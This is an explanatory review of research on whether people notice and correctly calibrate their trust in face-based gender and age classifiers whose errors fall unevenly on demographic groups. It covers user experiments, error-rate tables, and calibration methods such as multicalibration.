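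Staff who fix wrong gender labels all day might judge a classifier by its mistakes, since those are easy to see. It is harder to judge age estimates this way, because users can't correct an estimate unless they know the true age. Parents on Roblox know their child's age, and those who have had to correct an estimate may remember the mistake for longer than they would remember a correct estimate.

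The follow-up also included two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, in which a system classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the words that had influenced it most. Asking people to correct the label or the list of words did not significantly affect trust or perceived accuracy. The text and face systems all stayed at 80 per cent accuracy throughout, but people in both text experiments thought the system became more accurate from the first round to the last, while people who judged the boxes around faces thought that system became less accurate.

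Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in a system when its errors are obvious, but that they may come to agree with it when the task is partly a matter of opinion, such as choosing the important words in a text. They didn't vary subjectivity within a single experiment, and the text system also showed reasons for its answers, which may have persuaded people instead. If the cause is how obvious the errors are, staff who use the same software for months could come to think that its gender labels were getting worse and its age estimates better, even though neither had changed.

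## Do people notice when errors fall mostly on one group?

People notice uneven errors when a demonstration makes them obvious, but an accurate gender classifier usually makes too few errors for its users to see a pattern. Users who haven't noticed a pattern have no reason to trust the software less for some groups than for others. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments that used a real gender classifier's results. Most of the other evidence comes from studies of software that labels facial expressions, which is a different task from judging gender or age. Comparable experiments on age estimators are hard to find.

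### One classifier's errors, shown in two ways

Owens and colleagues audited four gender classifiers, then asked lay people how biased one of them seemed. They used Kairos's results for Black faces because the bias in them was subtle. The researchers thought people might see strong bias in any display of results from a classifier as inaccurate as Deepface.

| Faces | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly | Error rate |
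|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 164 | 16 | 8.9% |
| Black men | 145 | 6 | 4.0% |

Each participant judged these results twice, once as a table of the four counts without the error rates, and once with four of the audit's averaged faces, one for each count. Participants believed they were judging new programs from two different companies. They rated each program from 1 (very biased) to 7 (very unbiased), then rated how acceptable it would be to use for three purposes, with 7 meaning very acceptable.

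The first experiment had 228 participants, of whom 151 were white and 23 were Black. The second had 223 participants, all Black. In the table of average ratings below, an asterisk next to a rating of the faces means it differed significantly from the same people's rating of the counts.

| Rating | Mostly white sample, counts | Mostly white sample, faces | Black sample, counts | Black sample, faces |
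|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of bias | 4.04 | 3.87 | 4.09 | 3.61* |
| Use in airport security | 4.19 | 4.11 | 4.05 | 3.57* |
| Use in identity verification | 4.22 | 4.08 | 4.11 | 3.63* |
| Use in targeted advertising | 4.16 | 3.96* | 4.29 | 3.86* |

Participants in both samples rated the counts close to 4 on average, the midpoint of the seven-point scale. Most of them could have been unsure, or they could have disagreed with each other. The standard deviation in the first sample was 1.79, close to the 2 that an even spread over all seven options would give, so many participants probably had a definite opinion in one direction or the other.

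The right answer is also unclear. The error rate for women was more than twice the rate for men, but the comparison rested on only 22 errors. A standard test on the four counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, so a classifier equally accurate for both groups would produce a gap this large about one time in 14. Participants could reasonably have thought the evidence inconclusive. They would have had more reason for suspicion if they had known that the other three classifiers in the audit also did worst on Black women.

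The averaged faces made the program seem more biased to Black participants, lowering their rating by about half a point. At the end, participants said which company's program they thought was more biased. In the Black sample, 30 per cent chose the one shown as faces and 18 per cent the one shown as counts, while in the mostly white sample about 22 per cent chose each. More than half of each sample said the two were similarly biased, which was correct because both displays came from the same results.

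However, the faces do not show how often the classifier made mistakes. Owens and colleagues made one average face for each count, whatever its size, so the face for 6 men was as prominent as the face for 164 women. Viewers could see that the women labelled as men had darker skin, and might reasonably call that bias, but they could not tell from the faces that the error rate was higher for women.

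Neither experiment included a fair classifier for comparison, so we can't tell how well people distinguish a biased classifier from a fair one. The averaged faces from a fair classifier might also have looked biased, because any gender classifier is likely to make its mistakes on faces that are unusual for their gender. Owens and colleagues also didn't measure trust. Their closest measure was acceptability, but a person could believe every label the software gave and still object to its use at an airport.

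### What a user would see in forty faces

Someone who uses a classifier at work sees people one at a time, not a table of counts or averaged faces, and notices some of the wrong labels. How likely they are to see a pattern depends on how many people they see and how much the error rates differ between groups.

Suppose a user watches a classifier with Kairos's error rates label 20 Black women and 20 Black men, and recognises every mistake. On average, the classifier will mislabel 1.8 of the women and 0.8 of the men, but one user could easily see different numbers. The next table gives the chance of each outcome, assuming that errors on different faces are independent. The last column is for a classifier that gets 6.6 per cent of each group wrong, which is Kairos's error rate for the two groups combined.

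| What the user sees | Kairos's error rates | Same error rate for both |
|---|---|---|
| More errors on women | 62% | 37% |
| Equally many errors | 23% | 26% |
| More errors on men | 16% | 37% |

Nearly four in ten users would not see more errors on the women than on the men, and some of them would see more errors on the men. About 7 per cent would see no errors. Users who did see more errors on the women would have only weak evidence of bias, because more than a third of people using a classifier that was equally accurate for men and women would also see more errors on the women.

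The chance of seeing more errors on women than on men rises slowly as the number of faces grows, reaching about 90 per cent with 100 women and 100 men. A researcher would need about 390 of each for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant gap.

Larger gaps are much easier to see. Face++ mislabelled about 12 per cent of the women in the audit and none of the men, so about 92 per cent of users would see more errors on women after viewing results for 20 women and 20 men. Almost all Deepface users would see more errors on women.

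These figures assume a user who keeps an accurate count for each group and sees equal numbers of both. In a shop with three female customers for every male one, a classifier with the same error rate for both would make about three times as many errors on women, and a shop assistant who remembered only the mistakes might conclude that it was biased. Staff seldom discover an age estimator's mistakes, so they could miss even a gap as large as the ones NIST found between girls from different regions.

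### When the bias is impossible to miss

Several experiments on facial expressions used a much sharper contrast. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people in the United States a website called Emotion Reader, presented as an AI system that recognised emotions in photographs. The website used no AI, so the researchers could decide what it got right.

Participants first saw a sample of the photographs that had supposedly trained the system. Some saw happy and sad faces that were all labeled correctly, and others saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong. Participants then either saw the system classify two white and two Black faces or saw no results. The biased version of the system got only the two white faces right, while the unbiased version got all four right.

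People noticed the difference. They rated the biased version 4.07 on average and the unbiased version 1.70, on a scale from 1 to 7 where a higher score meant more racial bias. Chen and Sundar conclude that users will form a strong opinion about a system's racial bias even if it fails only once or twice.

However, the average of 4.07 was only about the middle of the scale, even though the system had failed on every Black face and no white one. Caution would have been reasonable with so few examples, because if a system gets two of these four faces wrong at random, both will be Black one time in six.

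The researchers also asked about three kinds of trust. Cognitive trust is based on the system's competence and reliability, and affective trust on an emotional bond with it. Behavioural trust is their term for a person's stated willingness to act on the system's output. This differs from reliance, because participants had no decisions to make in the experiment. The table shows estimated cognitive trust, out of 7, for people who found the training data less credible and for those who found it more credible.

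| Credibility of the training data | No results shown | Biased results | Unbiased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.37 | 3.53 | 4.61 |
| Medium | 4.87 | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| High | 5.62 | 3.66 | 5.75 |

People who found the training data credible had much more cognitive trust in the system, unless they had seen the biased results. Those who had seen the biased results had low trust, whatever they thought of the data.

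Chen and Sundar's experiment shows that people noticed the bias, but it doesn't show that the bias was why they trusted the system less. The biased version was also less accurate, getting two faces right out of four instead of all four. The experiment had no version that got one white face and one Black face wrong, and a system that failed equally on both groups might have lost just as much trust.

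By contrast, affective trust and willingness to act on the output were higher among people who found the training data credible, even after they had seen the system fail on both Black faces. Chen and Sundar worry about overtrust and suggest that participants may have dismissed the two mistakes as a one-off. If this carries over to age checks, a shop assistant who has heard good things about how a device was trained might keep acting on its results after noticing that it often fails for one group of customers.

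### Can people spot bias in the training data?

*Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) tested whether people could predict a classifier's bias from the photographs used to train it, which would let them notice the bias before the classifier made mistakes. The three experiments had 769 participants in total and again used a system that recognised emotions. Penn State describes the designs in its account of the work, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*.

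In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. A system trained on such data could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In the second, some participants saw training data with only white faces, happy and sad. The third recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of training data:

- happy white faces and sad Black faces
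- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- white faces only
- Black faces only
- faces in which race and emotion were unrelated

The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. Across the three experiments, most participants noticed no bias. Chen had earlier described a similar result from a conference paper, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications*. In that study, people judged a sample of happy white and unhappy Black faces to be just as biased as a racially balanced one. The system's performance did persuade participants that it was biased. Chen told Penn State that once they saw it misjudge Black faces and do well on white ones, they ignored the training data and judged by the results.

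Sundar was surprised that people missed the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". To recognize the bias, they had to see that link and also know that software can learn from a coincidence in its training data, which is not obvious to someone without training in AI. The published results don't separate people who overlooked the pattern from people who saw it and thought it harmless. Participants who had seen no results were also asked about the system's fairness, and some may have said "equal" because they had no evidence against it.

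The equivalent for a gender classifier would be training data in which most of the women had light skin and most of the men dark skin. Software trained on it could learn to treat dark skin as a sign of a man, as the averaged faces from Kairos hint. Judging by the expression experiments, few lay people would notice the problem in the training data. Most will never see that data, so they have to judge by performance. The systems in these experiments made that easy by failing on every Black face. Kairos labelled 91 per cent of Black women correctly, so its errors would probably be harder to notice.

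### Signs of diversity

Companies can also tell users that their training data is diverse. In Chen and Sundar's *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), 597 people used another version of the emotion system. The experiment varied whether they saw signs of racial diversity in the training data, whether they saw signs of racial diversity among the people who had labelled the data, whether the results were racially biased, and whether the system asked for feedback.

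Either sign of diversity led people to expect fairer treatment from the system, and those who expected it trusted the system more. Chen and Sundar (2023) cite the dissertation behind this experiment as evidence that people who expected fairness could trust the system more even after seeing biased results.

Diverse training data is a reasonable clue to how evenly a classifier performs across groups, but it doesn't replace measuring the error rate. A developer could truthfully advertise a varied collection of faces while its age estimator still mistook far more 17-year-old girls from West Africa for adults than 17-year-old girls from East Asia. A buyer who relied on the advertisement would trust the software more without knowing any better which groups it misjudges.

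Chen had expected that people would be more willing to use a biased AI system if they could help correct it, but asking for their feedback made no significant difference, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*. When the system was unbiased, asking for feedback made people less willing to use it, particularly white participants, who took the request as a sign that the system was less useful.

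### Why some people notice more than others

In the third training-data experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias, often only when the unhappy faces were all Black. Owens and colleagues also found their clearest effect among Black participants. They suggest that people who often face algorithmic bias may be more sensitive to it, and that Black participants may be better at seeing subtle differences between Black faces. Earlier research supports the second idea, since it found that people tend to remember faces of their own race better.

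Owens and colleagues' results favour skill with faces as the explanation. If Black participants had been more suspicious of the classifier in general, they should also have rated the counts as more biased, but their average was 4.09, compared with 4.04 in the mostly white sample. The two samples' ratings differed noticeably only when participants saw faces. The evidence is thin because it compares two separate experiments, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference between the two effects is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. Pictures of misclassified Black people may also have affected Black participants emotionally in a way that a table of numbers didn't.

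Skill with faces is a poor explanation for the training-data result. Anyone can see that a row of sad faces is all Black, and it takes no more skill than it would with happy faces. The condition with sad Black faces differed because it portrayed Black people negatively. Experience of such portrayals, or a stronger motive to look out for them, would explain the result better.

People's experience of discrimination may affect how harmful they find biased results. In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) asked 2,179 Americans how harmful they found the bias in image search results, such as a search for "doctor" that returned only white men. People who had experienced more discrimination in everyday life gave higher ratings for all three types of bias in the study.

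Participants from the affected group were more likely than others to rate biased results as harmful when the bias concerned gender, but not when it concerned race. Sixty-nine per cent of participants from marginalised genders rated the male-only results as harmful, compared with 45 per cent of other participants. For results that showed only white people, the figures were 63 per cent among participants from marginalised races and 66 per cent among the rest. Asking a Black colleague to check a classifier for racial bias may therefore not be enough. These are ratings of harm, though, and a person can notice a bias without thinking it harmful.

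Some participants called a one-sided result harmless because it included people of several races, and overlooked other groups that were missing. People could make a similar mistake with a gender classifier if they checked only whether it was equally accurate for Black and white men, because they would miss errors that fall mainly on Black women.

Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people react more strongly when they are the ones who lose out. They asked 604 Americans to think of a friend of another race but the same gender, age, education and economic status, and to imagine nine situations in which an automated system treated the two differently. In one situation, an airport face-recognition kiosk let one friend through and sent the other to an officer. Half of the participants imagined that they were at a disadvantage, and half imagined that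 their friend was. Average trust in the systems, out of 7, was as follows:

| Participants | Participant at a disadvantage | Friend at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| People of colour | 2.49 | 2.89 |
| White people | 2.84 | 2.57 |

Self-interest would explain the first row but not the second, in which white participants trusted the systems more when they themselves lost out. The simplest reading is that both groups had the least trust when the system put a person of colour at a disadvantage compared with a white person. This is not exact, because 42 per cent of the participants of colour chose a friend who was also not white. White participants also thought such systems were less likely to disadvantage them in real life, so they may have seen a bad result for themselves as chance and one for their friend as discrimination.

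Each scenario in this experiment told participants who had lost out, so they didn't have to notice it themselves. The experiment suggests that white users would also lose trust in a classifier that failed mostly on Black women if they knew about it, and that their main difficulty is finding out. The training-data experiments support this, because white participants saw little wrong until they saw the system's mistakes.

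Experience does not always make people more wary, either. In another conference paper, summarised by Elon University, Chen and Sundar found that expecting AI to be fair could restore trust in a racially biased system, but only among non-white users who believed strongly in the "machine heuristic", roughly the idea that machines are more objective than people. People who have met a lot of human prejudice might have good reason to hope that software will be fairer, and so be slower to give up on it.

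None of these studies reports whether a gender classifier had ever misgendered the participants themselves. Owens and colleagues' second sample, of 99 Black women and 120 Black men, allows a partial test. Both groups should have had similar skill with Black faces, but the women were more likely to have had software mistake their gender. If experience matters most, the women should have rated the classifier as more biased than the men did. The paper doesn't report that comparison, but the researchers have published their data, so someone else could make it.

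## Can one level of trust fit a classifier whose accuracy differs by group?

A user can know a classifier's overall accuracy exactly and still trust it too much on some people's faces and too little on others'. Lee and See compare one level of trust with one level of capability, but a face classifier's capability depends on whose face it classifies.

Suppose a gender classifier labels 98 per cent of one group correctly and 80 per cent of another. The first group makes up 90 per cent of the faces and the second 10 per cent, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80 = 96.2 per cent. A user who has learned this figure trusts the classifier to be right 96.2 per cent of the time for both groups.

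| Group | Share of faces | Accuracy | Trust | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 90% | 98% | 96.2 | −1.8 |
| Smaller | 10% | 80% | 96.2 | +16.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | 96.2% | 96.2 | 0 |

The gaps cancel out because the larger group has nine times as many people. By the usual test this user is perfectly calibrated, yet they overtrust the classifier by 16.2 points whenever it classifies someone from the smaller group.

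Squaring the gaps before averaging them stops them from cancelling. If T is the user's trust, C the overall accuracy, C₉ the accuracy for group g and w₉ that group's share of the faces, then

Σ w₉(T − C₉)² = (T − C)² + Σ w₉(C₉ − C)²

Learning the overall accuracy brings the first term on the right to zero. The second term depends only on the classifier and the mix of faces, so no single level of trust can reduce it. In the example its square root is 5.4 points.

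Because of this gap, a user who gets 90 per cent of both groups right unaided, and whose mistakes are independent of the classifier's, would do better to follow the classifier only for the larger group. When the two disagree about someone in that group, the classifier is right 84 per cent of the time, but for the smaller group the user is right 69 per cent of the time. Following the classifier only for the larger group raises the user's overall accuracy by only one point compared with always following it, from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent, but it halves the smaller group's error rate, from 20 to 10 per cent.

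Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of faces. If half of a shop's customers belonged to the smaller group, overall accuracy would be 89 per cent, and trust of 96.2 would be too high even on average.

### Does specificity already cover groups?

Lee and See's framework may already cover differences between groups. Their definition of temporal specificity includes adjustments a person should make when "the situation or context changes and affects the capability of the automation". On a broad reading, each new customer is a new situation. The classifier is 98 per cent accurate for one customer's group and 80 per cent accurate for the next customer's, so trust with high temporal specificity would change from one customer to the next. Functional specificity could also cover these differences if judging older faces and judging younger ones counted as separate sub-functions.

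On a narrower reading, a change of context is a change in the machine or its surroundings, such as dusk falling on a camera. A different customer walking in would not count, because the software, the camera and the light all stay the same. A classifier could have the same overall error rate every week for a year while most of its errors fell on one group. A user who adjusted their trust only in response to changes over time would then see no reason to adjust it, and would keep the same level of trust for everybody.

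A deeper problem with the broad reading is that Lee and See define trust in terms of the user's own goals. The user in the example gains one percentage point by treating the groups differently, and might reasonably decide that it isn't worth the effort. Most of the benefit goes to the people being classified, whose goals are not part of the definition.

The broad reading fits Lee and See's wording better, since they ask for trust that is sensitive to any change in context that affects capability. But it doesn't specify which groups to test, and a single trust rating can't show whether trust differs between them. Researchers can apply the framework to groups if they measure trust and accuracy separately for each one, though the framework doesn't require this.

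### Can people keep separate levels of trust?

Research on machines with several parts gives some idea of whether people can hold more than one level of trust at once. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, describe two strategies. A driver whose adaptive cruise control fails might lose trust only in the cruise control (component-specific trust) or also in the car's other automated systems (system-wide trust). Lopez et al. say it is unresolved which strategy people use.

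In Keller and Rice's *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults, each with its own automated aid. Rice, Winter and colleagues, in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (2016), report that the aids were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable, and that an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. They also note that the sample was small and came from one university, and that with only two gauges the bad aid made up half of the system. A related paper, Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants.

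Later experiments dealt with the second limit. Rice and colleagues describe two, one with four gauges and one with eight. In both, a single unreliable aid still affected how people treated the other aids. One gauge in eight is close to the smaller group's share of faces in the example above. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did.

Rice and colleagues then asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. They reported less trust in other devices on the plane, such as the autopilot and the landing gear, than people who imagined an uneventful flight. A faulty fuel light in an imaginary rental car had a similar effect on 120 others. Trust fell more for some devices than for others, so participants did not treat the whole vehicle as one unit.

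These results make it doubtful that users would trust a classifier more for some groups of faces than for others. Two gauges are visibly different objects, whereas a classifier shows its output for every face on the same screen. In the experiments, distrust spread from the bad aid to the good ones, but a shop assistant who sees mostly correct labels, and few customers from the smaller group, might instead extend their trust from the larger group to the smaller.

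In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied a closer parallel, an AI system that failed on some kinds of case and not others. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line and received advice about each from a system called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and neither earned nor lost money when they worked out the answer themselves. They saw the result after every choice, so they could learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

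Workers discovered the pattern in Marvin's failures when it was simple and the failures were consistent. One worker first suspected that Marvin failed only on small red circles, and needed about 45 rounds to learn that it failed on small circles in general. Performance was worse when there were two separate kinds of failure, and it generally fell as the number of visible features on the objects increased.

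Bansal and colleagues also made the pattern in Marvin's errors less reliable. The share of workers making the best choice still rose over time when Marvin was wrong on 70 or 85 per cent of the objects in the problem category and never wrong on others, but it stayed close to half when Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of the problem objects and 15 per cent of the others. Pay may partly explain this. Accepting Marvin's advice on the other objects earned only one cent on average in this last condition, compared with four cents when it never failed on them, so workers had less reason to learn the difference.

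"Black women" is a combination of two features, like "small circles", so the pattern in a gender classifier's errors is simple enough to learn. But real classifiers also make mistakes on everyone else, and the more accurate ones are usually right even for the group they classify least accurately. Kairos, the gender classifier whose results Owens and colleagues showed to lay people, mislabelled 9 per cent of Black women and 4 per cent of Black men. Marvin's failures were far more concentrated, and its users got feedback every time. The Marvin study also had only 25 workers per condition. The researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter to remove spam, so the results probably overstate how well the average user would do.

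Bansal and colleagues advise developers to prefer systems whose errors follow a simple, consistent pattern. For face classifiers, this advice could conflict with fairness. If a classifier failed on every woman over 70 and nobody else, staff would soon learn to ignore it for those customers, which would make it easy to work with but useless to those women. Spreading the same number of errors evenly across customers would be fairer, but the errors would be harder to anticipate.

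### The user sees the label, not the gender

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users details of how an AI system performs on subgroups of cases, which would save them from having to find the pattern themselves. With a gender classifier, though, an accurate description can lead users to distrust the wrong output, as Owens and colleagues' counts for Kairos show.

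| Faces | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 164 | 16 | 91% |
| Black men | 6 | 145 | 96% |
| Share of these labels that are right | 96% | 90% | |

The rows show that the classifier is more accurate on men. The columns show that its output "man" is less reliable than its output "woman", because the 161 people it called men include the 16 women it mislabelled. The output "man" therefore warrants more suspicion, though a user who heard that "the software is worse on women" might well become suspicious of "woman" instead.

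The row percentages are calculated separately for people of each true gender, which the user doesn't know for certain. The user knows the label and wants to know how likely it is to be right. In the experiment on judging whether someone was over 21, people may have confused these two measures when they took the program's success at recognising adults as a sign that its "Over 21" advice was reliable.

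How often a label is right also depends on who stands in front of the camera. For the label "man", the calculation is

Chance that "man" is right = (men's share × 0.96) ÷ (men's share × 0.96 + women's share × 0.09)

The next table applies Kairos's error rates for Black faces to different mixes of women and men.

| Women's share of the faces | "Woman" is right | "Man" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 99% |
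| 25% | 88% | 97% |
| 50% | 96% | 92% |
| 75% | 99% | 78% |
| 90% | over 99% | 55% |

When fewer than about 41 per cent of the faces are women's, "man" is a more reliable label than "woman". On a women-only app where 90 per cent of applicants were women, nearly half the people labelled men would be women. The software is the same in every row, so an operator can't assume that the level of trust that suits a label in one workplace will suit it in another without checking the proportion of women in each.

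Users could adjust their trust for each person by judging that person's gender themselves and recalling how accurate the software is for that gender, but someone who can do this reliably has little use for a gender classifier.

Age checks have a similar problem. The false positive rate is the share of people under the age limit whom the device passes, but a shop assistant who sees a green light wants to know how likely it is that this customer is under the limit. Suppose a device passes 5 per cent of minors and 90 per cent of adults. If 5 per cent of a shop's customers are minors, about 3 in 1,000 green lights will be for minors. At a kiosk beside a school, where half of the customers are minors, about 53 in 1,000 will be.

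### The same average error can call for opposite caution

Even separate accuracy figures for each group can mislead if they use the wrong measure. In Hanaoka's 2025 presentation *FATE*, NIST called mean absolute error a generic indicator of performance and warned that errors can be asymmetric. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also publish each group's average signed error, which shows whether a program tends to guess too old or too young.

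Suppose an age estimator's guesses are on average two years too low for group A and two years too high for group B, with a standard deviation of three years in both groups. The challenge age is 25.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 17-year-olds who pass | 0.04% | 2.3% |
| 27-year-olds who must show proof | 50% | 9% |

A user who matched their trust to the mean absolute error would trust the device equally for both groups. But the device passes more than 50 times as many 17-year-olds in group B as in group A, and stops more than five times as many 27-year-olds in group A as in group B. The user should therefore be more wary of a green light for someone in group B, and of a red light for someone in group A.

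Trust would therefore have to vary with the output as well as the group. Research on alarms separates how people respond to a warning from how they respond when there is none, and *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* combines that distinction with research on the use of several aids. A face-based age check would soon require too many levels of trust to be practical. NIST's six regions of birth, two sexes and two lights would give 24 levels, before the assistant considered the customer's age or the quality of the camera.

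### The objection to trusting by race

Users who adjust their trust by group must also sort people by race, sex or apparent origin. The program innovatrics-001 passed 22 per cent of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa as 25 or older. A shop assistant who learned this might start asking every young Black woman for identification, even after the program had passed her.

Most of the people checked would be adults. Suppose that five of 100 young women from this group are 17, and that the device passes 22 per cent of the 17-year-olds and 90 per cent of the adults. Checking everyone who gets a green light would catch about one 17-year-old and make about 86 adults prove their age. The assistant's trust would be better calibrated, but these women would have good reason to complain, because young women from other groups would get the same green light and not be checked.

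The sorting would also be inaccurate. NIST groups its figures by country of birth, which the assistant can't see. Someone who looks West African to the assistant may have been born in England. The assistant would be using an untested guess to correct the software's errors.

Ignoring the difference in accuracy also treats the groups unequally. In the two-group example, it leaves one in five people in the smaller group with the wrong label, and a user who adjusted for the difference could halve that rate.

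Researchers can measure whether users overtrust a classifier for one group without telling them to treat that group differently. If they find a large gap, the operator can switch to another program, require proof of age from everyone or stop using the software. These responses fit the evidence better than asking a shop assistant to remember error rates by race.

### Trusting the image or the score instead

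Users could also adjust their trust to factors unrelated to race, such as image quality, which affected accuracy in NIST's tests. An assistant who sees that a customer is standing in shadow or looking away can reasonably trust the estimate less. Lee and See's idea of a changed context covers this case.

Image conditions explain only some of the differences, though. The large gaps between 17-year-olds from different regions appeared in immigration-office photographs, which NIST describes as having a plain background, with glasses removed beforehand. An assistant who trusted every clear image equally would therefore still overtrust the device for some groups.

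Software can sometimes adjust to the individual. Hanaoka reports that when programs also received an earlier photograph of the same person with the age recorded, the mean absolute error of idemia-001 fell from 3.0 years to 2.0, and that of neurotechnology-001 from 5.5 to 3.6. This could help someone who always looks older than they are, whatever group they belong to. A website might be able to use this method for returning users, but a shop serving strangers could not, because it would have no earlier photographs of them.

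A confidence score is more widely available. If the software shows 97 for one face and 65 for another, the user can trust the first output more without considering either person's race. This works only if the scores match the classifier's accuracy within each group. A classifier that attached a score of 96.2 to every output in the two-group example would be calibrated overall, since 96.2 per cent of those outputs would be right. But its scores would be 16.2 points too high for the smaller group, so a user who relied on them would still trust the outputs for that group too much.

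### Calibration within many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter requirement called multicalibration. The developer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap. For every group S in the collection and every score v, the score must be close to the truth:

|v − share of outputs in S with score v that are right| ≤ α

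Here α is the largest error the developer will accept, though the full definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of cases. In the two-group example, a classifier could meet the requirement by showing scores of 98 for the larger group and 80 for the smaller. A user could then follow the score without knowing anyone's group.

*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes a weaker requirement, multiaccuracy, under which the average score only has to match the average accuracy in each group. Suppose half of the smaller group's outputs score 70 and are right 90 per cent of the time, while the other half score 90 and are right 70 per cent of the time. Both averages are 80, but a user who trusted higher scores more would put more trust in the less accurate outputs.

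Multicalibration requires enough faces of known age or gender from each group, and these may be hard to get. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first derive a simple upper bound on the number of examples needed, which grows with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving that share multiplies the bound by 64. They then show how to reduce this bound, but protecting small groups still takes a lot of data.

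The software must also be able to identify the groups from the data it has. A photograph doesn't record where someone was born, so the software would have to use features such as skin tone or lighting. The groups need not explicitly involve race, and might be "dark images taken from above". If a developer does choose racial groups, the software sorts people by race so that the shop assistant, who would probably do it badly, doesn't have to. Some people may object just as much to being classified by software.

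For a gender classifier, this condition excludes "women", the group that matters most, because the software would need to know a person's gender before judging it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the general point with forecasts for two cities. A program predicts an 80 per cent chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and 20 per cent in city B, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than B's, though they were just as sunny. The forecasts were still as good as they could be, because nobody could have identified the sunny days in advance.

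A developer can calibrate a gender classifier's scores for people it labels "man", which would tell users, for example, that only 90 per cent of those labels are right. This would keep the labels from misleading users, but only while the mix of women and men stayed the same as in the developer's data. It would still not show which of the people labelled "man" were women.

Better-calibrated scores also don't make the classifier equally accurate across groups. Even when scores are calibrated, one in five outputs with a score of 80 is wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a developer can make an existing predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared error. But they also note that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict, so an age check with well-calibrated scores could still pass more minors from one group than from another.

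### Scores that suit the person reading them

A confidence score can be right on average and still mislead someone who combines it with their own judgement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that a rational user becomes more willing to act as either the software's confidence or their own rises. They prove that in some situations nobody who follows this rule can make the best decisions, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

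An invented age check shows how this can happen. The device puts the chance that a customer is 25 or over at either 60 or 80 per cent, and the assistant is either doubtful or fairly sure that the customer is old enough. Each of the four combinations contains a quarter of the customers. The table gives the percentage who really are 25 or over.

| | Device shows 60% | Device shows 80% |
|---|---|---|
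| Assistant doubtful | 30% | 90% |
| Assistant fairly sure | 90% | 70% |

Averaged over both rows, the device's scores are exactly right. The assistant's judgement is useful too, since 80 per cent of the customers they feel fairly sure about are old enough, compared with 60 per cent of those they doubt. But when the device gives a high score and the assistant feels fairly sure, only 70 per cent of customers are old enough. Heavy make-up may mislead both the assistant and the device.

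If the shop wants to sell only when the chance is at least 80 per cent, the assistant should sell in the two cases marked 90 and ask for proof in the others. When the assistant is fairly sure about a customer, this means selling if the device shows 60 but not if it shows 80. An assistant who treats a higher score as a stronger reason to sell would not arrive at this rule.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose applying multicalibration to groups defined by the user's own confidence. If the device's 80 really means 90 when the assistant is doubtful and 70 when they are fairly sure, the device would show those figures instead. Nobody has to sort customers by race, but the system has to record how confident the user is before showing a score, and the developer needs many cases with known ages at each level of confidence. Two assistants could also see different scores for the same customer.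 This method alone wouldn't guarantee accurate scores for each demographic group, because an assistant can be equally doubtful about people from several groups.

To look for the problem in real decisions, the researchers used existing data from 471 Americans who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes. People who had the software's advice did better than the software alone only on the city photographs, where the software's confidence also fitted best with their own. Because the four tasks differ in many other ways, this comparison can't establish the cause, and the researchers urged caution about their conclusions until someone ran an experiment.

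*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red, and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for the first three groups of players, but the researchers varied how well its confidence aligned with the players' by biasing which cards the players saw.

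Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-fitting groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess than those in the worst-fitting group. A fourth group saw the same biased cards as the worst-fitting group, but with scores corrected by multicalibration. Their final guesses were only about 2 points better than the worst-fitting group's, and the evidence for that gain was weak among players who had started with the wrong colour.

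The smaller figure is more relevant for face classifiers, because a developer can correct the scores but can't choose what a shop assistant notices in a customer's face. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from more data or finer correction. Their correction data came from 302 extra players of a simple card game, in which everyone could learn the right answer. An age-check company would have to collect such data from shop assistants, along with the true ages of customers, who usually aren't asked.

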